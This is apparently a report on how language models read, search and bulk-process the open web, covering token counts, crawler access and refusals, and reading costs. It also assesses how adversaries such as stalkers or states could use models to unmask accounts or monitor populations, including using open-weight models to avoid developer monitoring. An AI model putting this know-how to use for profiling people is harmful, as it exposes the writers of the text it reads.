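# How well language models can read, summarise and act on the open internet, and what that gives developers and adversaries

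## What it means for a machine to read the web

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. These companies now also supply tools that let a model search the web and open pages while it answers a question, and anyone with a large collection of documents can have a model go through all of them.

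When people say an AI has read a web page, they may mean that the page was in its training data, that the model opened it a minute ago, or that the model processed it along with a million others in a batch. These processes differ in how much of the web they cover and in what they leave behind, so it helps to distinguish them before asking how well each one works.

### Tokens and context windows

Models process text in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, and notes that the count varies with the model and the language. Capitals and spaces also matter, so "red" and "Red" are different text to a model. At that average, a 1,500-word news article comes to about 2,000 tokens.

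The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once. The question, any pages the model has opened, the working notes that many current models write before they answer, and the answer must all fit inside it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a model overview from September 2026, gives a window of one million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words. That is enough for about 370 articles of 1,500 words, at about 2,700 tokens each. The same window would hold about 750,000 words, or 500 such articles, with the larger tokens of Anthropic's earlier models. A token count is therefore an unreliable measure of how many pages will fit unless one knows which model's tokens are being counted.

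A context window of a million tokens, though large for a single question, can hold almost none of the web. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the San Francisco company Essential AI, presents a collection of web text that runs to 24 trillion tokens. That is enough to fill the window 24 million times, and the collection covers only part of the web. A model can take in only selections from the web, and a good deal depends on what selects them.

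### Training, live search and bulk processing

Training begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and downloads pages in bulk to make a stored copy of part of the web. Most web-scale training sets draw on Common Crawl, an archive that *Essential-Web v1.0* describes as covering 18 years and more than 250 billion pages. Software then runs the text through the model and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the text better. The model keeps only a trace of the pages in these numbers, usually strong for a fact that thousands of pages repeat and faint or absent for something that one page mentioned once. It cannot go back and check the page, and it has no knowledge of anything after its training ended.

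In live search, the text of a page goes into the context window while the model is answering, and the parameters do not change. The model can quote the page, link to it and use news published that morning. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, Claude searches when a request depends on recent events, current prices, or people and organisations that may have changed, and answers from training when the knowledge is settled. OpenAI lets developers restrict its search tool to stored copies of pages, so a search does not always fetch the live page.

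In bulk processing, someone who already has a collection of documents asks the model the same question about each one. OpenAI's *Scaling social science research* gives the example "how family-friendly is this job listing?", which a researcher can ask about thousands or millions of listings, using the GABRIEL toolkit to get a score for each. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a measurement tool*, applied GABRIEL to speeches in the US Congress. For each year from 1880 to 2022, they took about 5,000 words from each of 250 members and had the model score every transcript from 0 to 100 on questions such as how far it supports engagement abroad. The average scores rise around the First World War and again after the United States entered the Second, and they also reflect the period of the Cuban missile crisis.

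But the model read only one transcript at a time. The historical pattern appeared only when the researchers compared the scores. Bulk processing generally works this way, so a model will miss any fact that emerges only from comparing two documents, unless a further step brings them together.

The routes can also be combined, as when Essential AI used bulk processing to prepare training material. A small model labelled each of 23.6 billion documents by topic, page type, complexity and quality, which took about a week on 512 chips. Writing a filter to extract every decent chemistry page then takes under 15 minutes. The labels are coarse, and the small model learned them from a larger model's output, so it repeats some of the larger model's mistakes. Someone with other interests could use the same method to assign different labels.

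Asirvatham and colleagues combined live search with bulk processing to study what American schools teach. There is no clean record of history curricula by county, and the information is scattered across school websites, teachers' pages and local news. They had a model run many searches for each county and write a report on what US history teaching there emphasises. A model then compared the reports in pairs to rank the counties. A page that the searches missed could not affect the ranking.

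Website owners can control these routes separately to some extent. A site's robots.txt file states which crawlers may fetch which pages, but obeying it is voluntary. Anthropic runs one bot that collects pages for training, another that improves search results and a third that fetches pages to answer users' questions. It says all three respect the file. OpenAI has a similar division but notes that robots.txt rules may not apply to fetches triggered by a user. A page can therefore be absent from a model's training data and still appear in its answers, or the other way round.

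### The agent loop

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the context window as more text. The model then produces either an answer or another request, which is what people mean when they say the agent "decides" to continue. OpenAI lists the possible actions of its web search as searching, opening a page and finding something within a page.

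In a complete example published by Anthropic, a user asks when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born. The model says it will search and sends the query "claude shannon birth date". The search returns a Wikipedia page, with its address, title and text. The model answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and attaches a link with a short extract from the page. The exchange took one search, 6,039 tokens of input and 931 of output, so the model processed several thousand words to give a one-line answer. According to Anthropic's account of when Claude searches, it could have answered a question like this from training, but without a citation the user could not tell which page, if any, the answer was based on.

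If the question is instead how old Shannon was when "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" appeared, the first search yields a birth date and perhaps nothing on the paper. The model then sends a second query, opens a page about the paper, searches it for the date and finds July 1948. It subtracts the birth date and answers 32. If the page had said only "the late 1940s", a careful agent would have searched again instead of guessing.

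Not every search product runs this loop. Microsoft distinguishes between a quick mode, which sends the user's question straight to the search tool and bases the answer on the top-ranked sources, and an agentic mode, in which the model analyses the results and may search again. Anthropic reports that a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches and that a comparison can take ten or more. Deep research systems run for longer, gathering many sources and writing a report with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, describes these systems as converging on one cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and writing up. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one in which a lead agent plans the work and creates other agents that search in parallel.

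*AI for Auto-Research* describes the cycle as continuing until the system can write its report with sufficient confidence, and that confidence is usually the model's own estimate. Unless a developer adds a separate check, an answer from a model that stopped too early looks just like one that rests on enough evidence.

### Precision and recall

Much of what people want from automated reading is sorting, such as identifying which accounts belong to nurses or which posts criticise the government. A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge this work because it combines two kinds of error, including items that don't belong and missing items that do.

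Suppose a forum has ten anonymous accounts, four of which belong to nurses. A model labels five of the accounts as nurses and is right about three. Precision is the share of the model's picks that are correct, 3 out of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of the true cases that it found, 3 out of 4, or 75%. The model could reach perfect recall by picking all ten accounts, but precision would fall to 40%. If it picked only the account it was surest of, and that account did belong to a nurse, precision would be 100% but recall would be 25%.

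*Who Can See Through You?* (2025) reports a test in which GPT and human annotators each marked the private attributes that a viewer could infer from 100 images. On average, the annotators had also marked 89% of the attributes that GPT marked (precision), and GPT had marked 86% of theirs (recall). The test compared GPT with human judgement rather than with the truth about the people pictured, which is a common weakness of such figures.

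A model's precision does not carry over from one collection to another, because it depends on how common the target is as well as on the model's error rates. In the forum example, the model found three of the four nurses and wrongly picked two of the six other accounts. With the same error rates on 10,000 accounts, again including four nurses, it would still find three of them but would also wrongly pick some 3,300 other people, and its precision would drop below a tenth of one percent.

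### Developers and adversaries

In this report, a developer is the company that trains and runs a model. An adversary is any person, group or state, such as a stalker or a security ministry, that uses a model against the interests of the people whose text the model reads. These are roles, so one company could be both a developer and an adversary.

The simplest way for an adversary to get a model is to pay for access like everyone else, but that access comes with conditions. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for Anthropic's strongest generally available model, the company retains data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring and automatically routes many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models. Teams whose legitimate work suffers can apply for adjusted safeguards. These safeguards are meant to prevent cyberattacks and bioweapons, so a request to read through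 someone's old forum posts would probably not trigger them.

An adversary can also avoid the developer by downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and running it on its own machines. Essential AI built its labelling system from models of this kind. When the adversary runs the model itself, nobody outside keeps a record of its questions or can cut off the service. However, it has to supply the computers and loses the ready-made search tools.

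A developer has kinds of access and control that outsiders lack. It holds the text it has collected for training, chooses which safeguards apply to which users, and can retain what users send. It can also run versions of a model that are unavailable to outsiders. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 as having the capabilities of Claude Fable 5 without the safety classifiers (filters that flag dangerous requests), and offers it only through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing.

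### Why one weak link limits the whole

Developers and adversaries depend on much the same steps when they use a model to read the web. If the model isn't given the right documents, it must find them by searching. Its tools must be able to reach the page. It must then process the text at a speed and cost that suit the purpose, and report what the text says without fabrication, which here means giving a specific answer where the source contains none. Some tasks also require the model to act on a website, such as by filling in a form. Uses against people, such as identifying who is behind an account or monitoring a population, rely on these earlier steps and are affected by failures in any of them.

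A hypothetical example shows how losses accumulate. Suppose 100 pages are relevant to a question, 60 are accessible, the search finds half of those, and the model reads 90% of them correctly. That leaves 27 correctly read pages. Because most of the loss occurs before the model reads anything, perfect reading would raise the total only to 30, while a search that found every accessible page would double it to 54.

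Real systems restrict what a model can read, however well it reads. OpenAI limits the context window for web search to 128,000 tokens, roughly 96,000 English words, even when the underlying model can take in more. A site that opts out of OpenAI's search crawler can appear in ChatGPT's search answers only as a bare link. The main limit also depends on how the model gets its text. Bulk processing doesn't depend on search, but somebody must first obtain the collection.

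Multiplying the success rates of each step underestimates an agent's chance of success when the same information appears in many places on the web. Shannon's birth date is on many pages, and an agent needs only one of them. Similarly, an adversary who wants to unmask a single account may need only one revealing page. But a state that wants to know about everybody has to repeat the whole chain of steps for each person, including those about whom the web holds very little.

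## How much of the open web automated readers can reach

Measuring what share of the web a program can reach requires knowing the web's total size, but nobody keeps a register of web pages. Researchers therefore start with the indexed web, the part that search engines have recorded, and estimate the rest from it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Will we run out of data?* to predict when developers would run out of human writing to train models on. The paper's updated version gives figures for 2024.

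### Estimating the size of the web

The calculation needs a number of pages, an average amount of text per page and a rate for turning text into tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number of pages by inferring the size of Google's index from word counts. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each one occurs in a large sample of web documents, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages.

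Estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% confidence interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Google's own counts are also rough. Its API returns result counts about twice as high as those on its public search page for the same words.

An average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of text (interval 6,100 to 8,200), excluding the code that lays it out. A token takes up about 4 bytes (2 to 5), so 250 billion pages contain roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median is 510 trillion because it comes from simulating the uncertainty in all the inputs together, not from multiplying their central values.

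The same arithmetic applies to Common Crawl, which has about 75 billion distinct addresses. Its better-known figure of 250 billion pages includes repeat visits, and matches the estimate for Google's index only by coincidence. To estimate the size of the whole web, including pages behind logins, the paper starts with the text that people uploaded in 2024, roughly 180 to 500 trillion tokens. It scales that amount for each earlier year in proportion to the number of internet users, then adds up the years.

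| Part of the web | Median, trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Median estimates suggest that Common Crawl contains a quarter of the text on the indexed web, and that the indexed web contains a sixth of all the text on the web. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that the indexed web's share could be a few percent or well over half.

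Google's index seems not to have grown in a decade, even though the number of internet users has. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that dead links may cancel out new pages, since studies find that between 2% and 16% of links break each year. Or Google may keep the index at a fixed size and drop the pages it values least, in which case the estimate reflects Google's limit as much as the size of the web. The method may also miss growth outside the West. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, compared with 20% of the whole web by one outside estimate. Correcting for this would multiply the total by at most 2.25, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

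A more basic objection is that the web has no size to estimate. In *CC as % of the web?*, Allison (2025) asked Common Crawl's public forum how much of the open web the archive covers. Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied "0%, to quite a few decimal places", because servers now generate most pages on request, using the visitor's cookies, country and search terms. Rich Skrenta of Common Crawl agreed that the web is "fractally infinite" and warned that aggressive crawlers end up fetching endless useless content. For example, an online shop with 20 on/off filters has over a million possible addresses for the same few hundred products.

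This makes any percentage of the web's pages nearly meaningless. It distorts estimates of the web's text less, because those million addresses repeat the same product descriptions and a search engine has reason to leave most of them out. The 510 trillion tokens are best understood as the text Google found worth indexing. Thompson's other point, that a crawler like Common Crawl's records only a server's first response, is harder to set aside. A browser makes dozens or hundreds of further requests to build the page a person sees, so the crawler can visit an article and miss any comments that load only at that stage.

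### One month of Common Crawl

According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl ran from June 2 to June 18 and collected 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website, or one section of a large one). About 479 million of the page addresses were new to the archive. At 7,000 bytes a page, the text comes to about 3.7 trillion tokens. Between September 2025 and August 2026, Common Crawl's announced monthly crawls ranged from 1.97 to 2.61 billion pages.

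One month's crawl by Common Crawl is less than 1% of the estimated size of Google's index, but that understates what the archive holds. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that hardly change. A page missing from June's crawl may well be in an earlier one, so a single crawl can't show how complete the archive is.

Other gaps are permanent. The crawler cuts off files at 5 MiB (about five million characters of plain English), and it leaves out sites whose owners refuse it and anything behind a login. It also collects an average of only 51 pages per host (2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts). That may cover a small company's site, but it would be a small fraction of a forum with 100,000 threads. Someone who wants everything one forum member wrote would probably have to crawl the forum directly.

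### Who fetches pages now

In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had passed people online, by 57.5% to 42.5%, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*. Cloudflare's network stands between more than a fifth of websites and their visitors, so the company sees an unusually large share of requests.

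That split is for requests for HTML, the file that contains a page's text and structure. Bots made 35.49% of requests of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cloudflare data reported in TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). The two figures probably differ because a person's browser also requests every image, script and style sheet on the page, while most crawlers don't. The HTML figure is the better guide to how often people and bots open pages.

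Bot traffic is still a poor guide to whether AI outnumbers people. In IBM's *The web’s top user?*, Rynne Whitnah points out that the bots include scrapers and search-engine indexers that long predate chatbots. She adds that Google serves readers stored copies of pages, which probably lowers the human count. Her colleague Sandi Besen notes that one person's question to a research agent can set off some 20 searches, which makes the agent look like many bots.

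Digiday reported that TollBit, a company that helps publishers detect AI bots and charge them, found one AI visit for every 31 human visits on the sites it measured in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in 50 two quarters earlier. The count covers only the bots that TollBit recognised. It also doesn't measure how much models read, because a crawler can fetch a page once for a developer to process many times, or fetch it every day without anyone using it.

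Cloudflare's figures are more useful for showing what crawlers are used for. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. Mixed-use crawlers, which combine search with training or agent use, made over 36% of requests. That leaves less than 12% for all others, including the search-only crawlers that site owners have traditionally welcomed.

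### How many sites refuse AI crawlers

Site owners can refuse particular crawlers by name in robots.txt. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger replacement, such refusals were almost unknown in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the tokens in major training collections and more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained sites.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the million most-visited websites in August and September 2025. It found that 10.6% refused OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, while 9.1% refused Anthropic's and 9.5% refused Common Crawl's. Only 4.0% refused Googlebot, which collects pages for Google Search. Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2% refused GPTBot.

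Whether a site refuses crawlers also depends on what it publishes. In the study, 4.0% of shopping sites refused GPTBot, compared with 34.2% of the 3,668 news outlets. Among outlets that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check scores high for factual reporting, 55.4% refused it, compared with 3.7% of those scored low. A developer that respects these refusals therefore loses a larger share of good journalism than the overall refusal rate of a tenth suggests.

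It is less clear whether this has damaged training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in FineWeb, a cleaned English collection drawn from Common Crawl, the share of text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in 2025. A before-and-after comparison can't show that the refusals caused the fall, and the share of FineWeb that scored as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Over 20% of the educational text that Common Crawl gathered before 2024 came from sites that now refuse its crawler, but anyone with the old archives still has that text.

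Companies that want customers to find them have little reason to refuse AI crawlers. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, checked 569 startup websites on October 7, 2026. Only 3.2% refused any AI training crawler, and 0.5% refused an AI search crawler. The researchers sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, but they fixed their counting rules before collecting the data.

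Zyte, which sells scraping tools, reports a much higher figure in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026). Of 11,100 popular landing pages, 12.7% named AI crawlers in a refusal, and a further 27.2% had a catch-all rule against bots. The 12.7% is roughly consistent with the other estimates, but the 27.2% is hard to reconcile with the 4.0% of sites that refuse Googlebot, unless many sites with catch-all rules exempt search engines by name or block only some of their pages. A reasonable working estimate is that about a tenth of popular sites refuse AI training crawlers by name.

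Famous sites and quality newspapers refuse automated readers more often than smaller sites do. This helps adversaries, because much of what private people write is on those smaller sites.

### How often crawlers ignore a refusal

Obeying robots.txt is voluntary, so a crawler can download pages the file disallows. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. But TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that AI bots ignored it in 13.26% of their requests in the second quarter of that year, up from 3.3%. Digiday reported that TollBit's figure was 30% of AI scrapes by the fourth quarter.

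Much of the disagreement probably comes from grouping training crawlers with page fetchers, which open a page because a user has asked a question. PPC Land (2026) reports TollBit's finding that about 15% of the page fetchers identified in Europe in the first half of 2026 reached pages that site owners had placed off limits. ChatGPT's fetcher reached such pages on nearly half of the European sites that had refused it by name.

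TollBit counts every such request as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. Perplexity shares OpenAI's position that robots.txt may not apply to these fetches, and Google says its own user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. A good part of the bypassing TollBit measures is therefore done openly under stated policies, though that may not matter to a publisher whose robots.txt refused the request.

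These percentages shouldn't be read as a trend, because the earlier ones are shares of requests and the 15% is a share of fetchers. They also depend on which bots site owners choose to refuse. Only 9% of European sites refuse Claude's fetcher, against 26% in North America, and a bot that no site names in its rules can't break them. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem looking large, but it can also miss bots that disguise themselves as human visitors.

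Robots.txt mainly restrains companies that have a reputation to protect or a legal department. A stalker using a downloaded scraper, or a government ministry running its own crawler, can ignore the file.

### Blocks, payments and logins

A robots.txt file only asks crawlers to stay away, but site owners can also have their server, or a network such as Cloudflare's, refuse to send the page. Weiss and colleagues report that Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers by default on all new domains in July 2025. TollBit found that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots rose by 336% in the year to mid-2025. Surveys of robots.txt miss these blocks, so they understate how much of the web is closed to crawlers that identify themselves.

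This kind of block works only if the site recognises the bot. A bot that poses as an ordinary browser may get through, or it may face a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Current models can solve many of these puzzles, so sites also have to judge visitors by their behaviour, such as how fast they move from page to page.

Some publishers would rather charge bots than block them. TollBit can respond to a bot with a demand for payment, and Cloudflare first let publishers charge per crawl. In July 2026 Cloudflare moved towards paying publishers when an AI answer uses their content, PPC Land reports. Larger publishers negotiate directly with AI companies, and Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements since 2023. As a result, the same page can be open to one developer and closed to its rivals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington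 Post* and *Le Monde* all let OpenAI's crawlers in while refusing others.

Logins close off far more text than any of this. Villalobos and colleagues put Facebook's posts and comments at around 100 trillion tokens, not far short of everything in Common Crawl. To estimate the total for all closed platforms, they divided Facebook's total by its 3.6% share of web traffic, which gives about 3,000 trillion. The same method applied to Instagram gives 580 trillion. They trust the results only to within a factor of ten. Private messages would add over 1,000 trillion tokens.

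A login keeps out anonymous crawlers, but an agent can get in through the browser of someone who has an account. Some paywalled sites withhold the article from non-subscribers, which stops a crawler, while others send the full text and hide it with a script that a crawler doesn't have to run.

### Why search crawlers still get in

Publishers have let search crawlers in for decades because these crawlers bring them readers, as Cloudflare (2025) points out. Blocking even AI crawlers seems to reduce traffic. In research from Rutgers and Wharton cited by PPC Land, news publishers that did so lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Blocking Google would reduce traffic far more, since it supplies about 88% of sites' referral visits by Weiss and colleagues' count.

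The pages Googlebot collects also feed AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google Search. Britain's competition authority, quoted in Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage*, concluded that publishers have "no realistic option but to allow their content to be crawled". Site owners can block a separate name, Google-Extended, to keep their pages out of some of Google's generative models, but Mehri and colleagues note that this doesn't change what Googlebot collects.

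In *Your site, your rules*, published in July 2026, Cloudflare announced that from September 15 any customer who blocked training would also block Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's BingBot, because all three combine search with training. Cloudflare dropped that plan when the date arrived, and its *Have it both ways* (2026) instead presented a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, under which a site can disallow training and stay in search. The new setting blocks GPTBot and ClaudeBot while the three mixed-use crawlers keep collecting pages for search, according to Blaze Commerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026* (2026). Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reported that Google and Apple honour the opt-out from training, but that Bing's support for it in robots.txt was still pending. Site owners have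 to trust these companies to comply, since a server log records who took a page but not how the page was used.

The size of Google's advantage is uncertain. Weiss and colleagues say that Google has access to about twice as much information as the leading AI companies. Refusals in robots.txt can't explain that by themselves, because 96% of the top million sites admit Googlebot and 89% admit GPTBot. Even among the top thousand, Google would reach at most a third more sites. The rest would have to come from network blocks or from Googlebot collecting more pages on each site. Cloudflare, which sells the blocking tools, doesn't break the figure down.

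## How fast and how cheaply the text can be read

Once someone has the text of a page, it is cheap to have a model read it. At OpenAI's lowest list price in late 2026, one dollar pays for reading about 5,000 news articles of 1,500 words each. The cost of reading a forum, or the whole indexed web, can be worked out by multiplication, but some of the quantities are easy to get wrong.

### The cost formula

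Developers charge one price for the tokens a model takes in (input) and a higher one for the tokens it writes (output). The cost of a bulk job is therefore:

cost = (documents × tokens per document × input price) + (documents × tokens written per document × output price)

OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its GPT-6 models. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, says companies can now move routine extraction and summarising to this cheaper tier.

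Suppose a researcher wants to know which of a forum's 100,000 threads discuss a certain medicine. If a thread averages 2,000 tokens, reading them all uses 200 million tokens and costs $20. A five-token answer for each thread adds 25 cents. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens of working notes before each answer, the notes cost $50, more than twice as much as the reading. Google calls such notes thinking tokens and bills them at the output price. For simple sorting, it's worth keeping them short or turning them off.

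The instructions also count as input, so a 200-token question sent with every thread would add 10% to the reading cost. However, OpenAI charges only a tenth of the normal rate for input that its servers have recently processed and kept.

A budget is most likely to go wrong on the number of tokens per document, because the formula needs the average and people tend to picture a typical page. Dejan AI's *How Long Are Web Pages?* reports token counts for 44,684 pages, with a median of 3,201 and an average of 10,403. A budget based on the median would run out less than a third of the way through. The counts also imply that the 21% of pages longer than 10,000 tokens held at least 60% of the text. Cutting every page off at 10,000 tokens would save at least 40% of the cost but miss whatever comes later in the long ones.

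Dejan AI works in search marketing, and its sample includes academic papers and PDFs, which probably explains why its average is several times Common Crawl's average of about 1,750 tokens a page. The skew towards a few long documents is more likely than the average to hold for other samples of the web.

### One pass over the indexed web

Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate for the size of the indexed web is 510 trillion tokens. Reading that once with GPT-6 Luna, rounded to 500 trillion tokens, costs $50 million in input. The uncertainty about the web's size gives a range of $13 million to $210 million. Writing a 20-token label for each of some 250 billion pages adds only $2.5 million, but writing 1,000 tokens of working notes per page would add $125 million.

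Stronger models cost far more. The table's November prices for OpenAI's newer models come from *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), two pages of the price tracker ModelIndex.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Reading 500 trillion tokens | Writing 20 tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $50 million | $2.5 million |
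| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $150 million | $12.5 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1 billion | $50 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $4 billion | $200 million |

Customers who can wait for their results pay less. Google halves its prices for batch jobs, and OpenAI lists a half-price tier that would cut the cost of the Luna pass to about $25 million. Differences in token size can raise the cost. Claude Fable 5.1 splits text into smaller tokens, so it is more expensive to use than its price per token suggests.

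A state agency or a large company, but not a stalker, could afford the $50 million it would take to read the whole indexed web. Few people need to read that much. At Luna's price, reading everything by someone who has posted a million words online costs 13 cents, reading one month of Common Crawl costs about $370,000, and reading the whole archive costs about $13 million.

Each pass also answers only the questions it included. A question added later requires paying for another full pass, unless the first pass produced broad labels, like Essential AI's, that narrow the search.

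### Filtering in stages

The usual way to save money is to have a cheap model read everything and a stronger one read only what the cheap model picks out. Suppose Luna reads and labels the indexed web for $52.5 million and passes on 1% of it, or 2.5 billion pages with 5 trillion tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra can read those pages for $40 million and write 500 tokens about each for another $50 million, bringing the total to about $143 million. Having Astra do the same work on every page would cost $9 billion. Using GPT-6.2 Sol instead of Astra as the second model lowers the total to $75 million.

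These savings depend on how much text the filter lets through. Astra's input price is 80 times Luna's, so if more than 1.25% of the text passes, Astra's reading costs more than Luna's. At 10%, Astra's reading alone would cost $900 million.

A strict filter saves money but discards some relevant pages. If one page in 10,000 is relevant, or 25 million pages in total, and the filter catches 90% of them, the other 2.5 million never reach the stronger model, so recall cannot exceed 90%. Of the 2.5 billion pages that do pass, fewer than one in a hundred are relevant, so precision depends almost entirely on the stronger model.

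The same reasoning applies to companies that send all their work to the most expensive model. Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, says in *I/O 2026* that top companies process about a trillion tokens a day and would save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of that work from other frontier models to Gemini 3.5 Flash. That is a saving of about $3.40 per million tokens moved. Pichai was promoting Flash, but the figure is plausible given the gaps between list prices.

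Someone who runs a small model on their own or rented machines can filter the indexed web for much less than $50 million. The 512 chips that labelled Essential AI's 23.6 billion documents in about a week would take roughly 11 to 21 weeks to label the indexed web, which has about ten times as many pages and twenty times as many tokens. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, that would cost $2 million to $4 million, though the labels would be coarser than Luna's.

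All of these totals come from multiplying list prices, and a real project would also pay for failed requests, storage and engineers.

### Compared with a person

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. They read fiction slightly faster, at 260, because its words are shorter. Someone who read non-fiction at the average speed for 2,000 hours a year would read about 28.6 million words.

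The indexed web's 500 trillion tokens come to about 375 trillion words, which would take 13 million person-years to read once. According to Education Progress, most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute, which gives a range of 10 to 18 million person-years. Even at 800 words a minute, the ceiling it cites from laboratory work, reading it all would take nearly 4 million person-years.

At a wage of $15 an hour, 13 million person-years cost about $390 billion, nearly 8,000 times Luna's $50 million. The ratio is the same for a single article, which takes a person a little over six minutes, or $1.58 of paid time, and costs a fiftieth of a cent to read with the model.

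The comparison is unfair to people in one respect, because nobody would read the whole web to answer a question. An analyst searches, skims, skips and remembers names seen days earlier, while a model doing simple bulk processing does none of these things. The comparison is also generous to people, because no one can read at full speed for eight hours a day, all year, without losing concentration.

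The forum with 100,000 threads holds about 150 million words, which would take one person more than five years to read full-time. Anyone can now have a language model read all of it for $20. Previously, few people had both a reason to read it and the staff to do so.

### How much text models already process

According to Pichai, Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month across all its products in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) in May 2026. On the face of it, Google's models now process six times as much text every month as the indexed web contains.

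They almost certainly read much less than that. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued that an earlier total mostly reflects computing effort. Reasoning models write long working notes that users may never see, and even "Hi" can set off dozens of processing steps. According to an analysis the article cites, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the version before it. A change like that would multiply the total even if users asked the same questions about the same documents. The total probably also includes images, audio and video, but Google doesn't publish a breakdown.

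Reading the same text repeatedly raises the count further. A thousand users may ask about the same news story, and an agent that opens a page early in a task may send the page's text through the model again at each later step.

The figures for Google's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, exclude Google's own consumer products. They also count input and output tokens together, but they come closer to what an outside customer could buy. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) put the rate at 7 billion tokens a minute. Pichai gave about 19 billion in May 2026, which works out at a quarter of Google's monthly total, and Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave about 22 billion. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) put the rate at nearly 32 billion by late October, up 40% in three months. At that rate, processing 500 trillion tokens would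 take 11 days.

These totals are a poor measure of documents read, but they give some indication of capacity. A model can process the tokens of a page together but must write its answer one token at a time, which is largely why output costs five to eight times as much as input in the table above. Hardware that handles a mixture of reading and writing could therefore probably handle at least as many tokens if it only read. This argument is weaker if much of the total is repeated input, which takes little computing. But even if only a tenth of Google's 3.2 quadrillion monthly tokens were new text, that would be 320 trillion tokens a month, more than half the number in the indexed web.

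Bulk processing is also no longer unusual. Pichai says over 375 Google Cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past 12 months. Reading a trillion tokens with Luna costs $100,000.

### How fast the price is falling

The research group Epoch AI has tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

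None of the five benchmarks tests reading web pages. The rate also varies by test. It is 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Other estimates vary more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of about 3-fold a year on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

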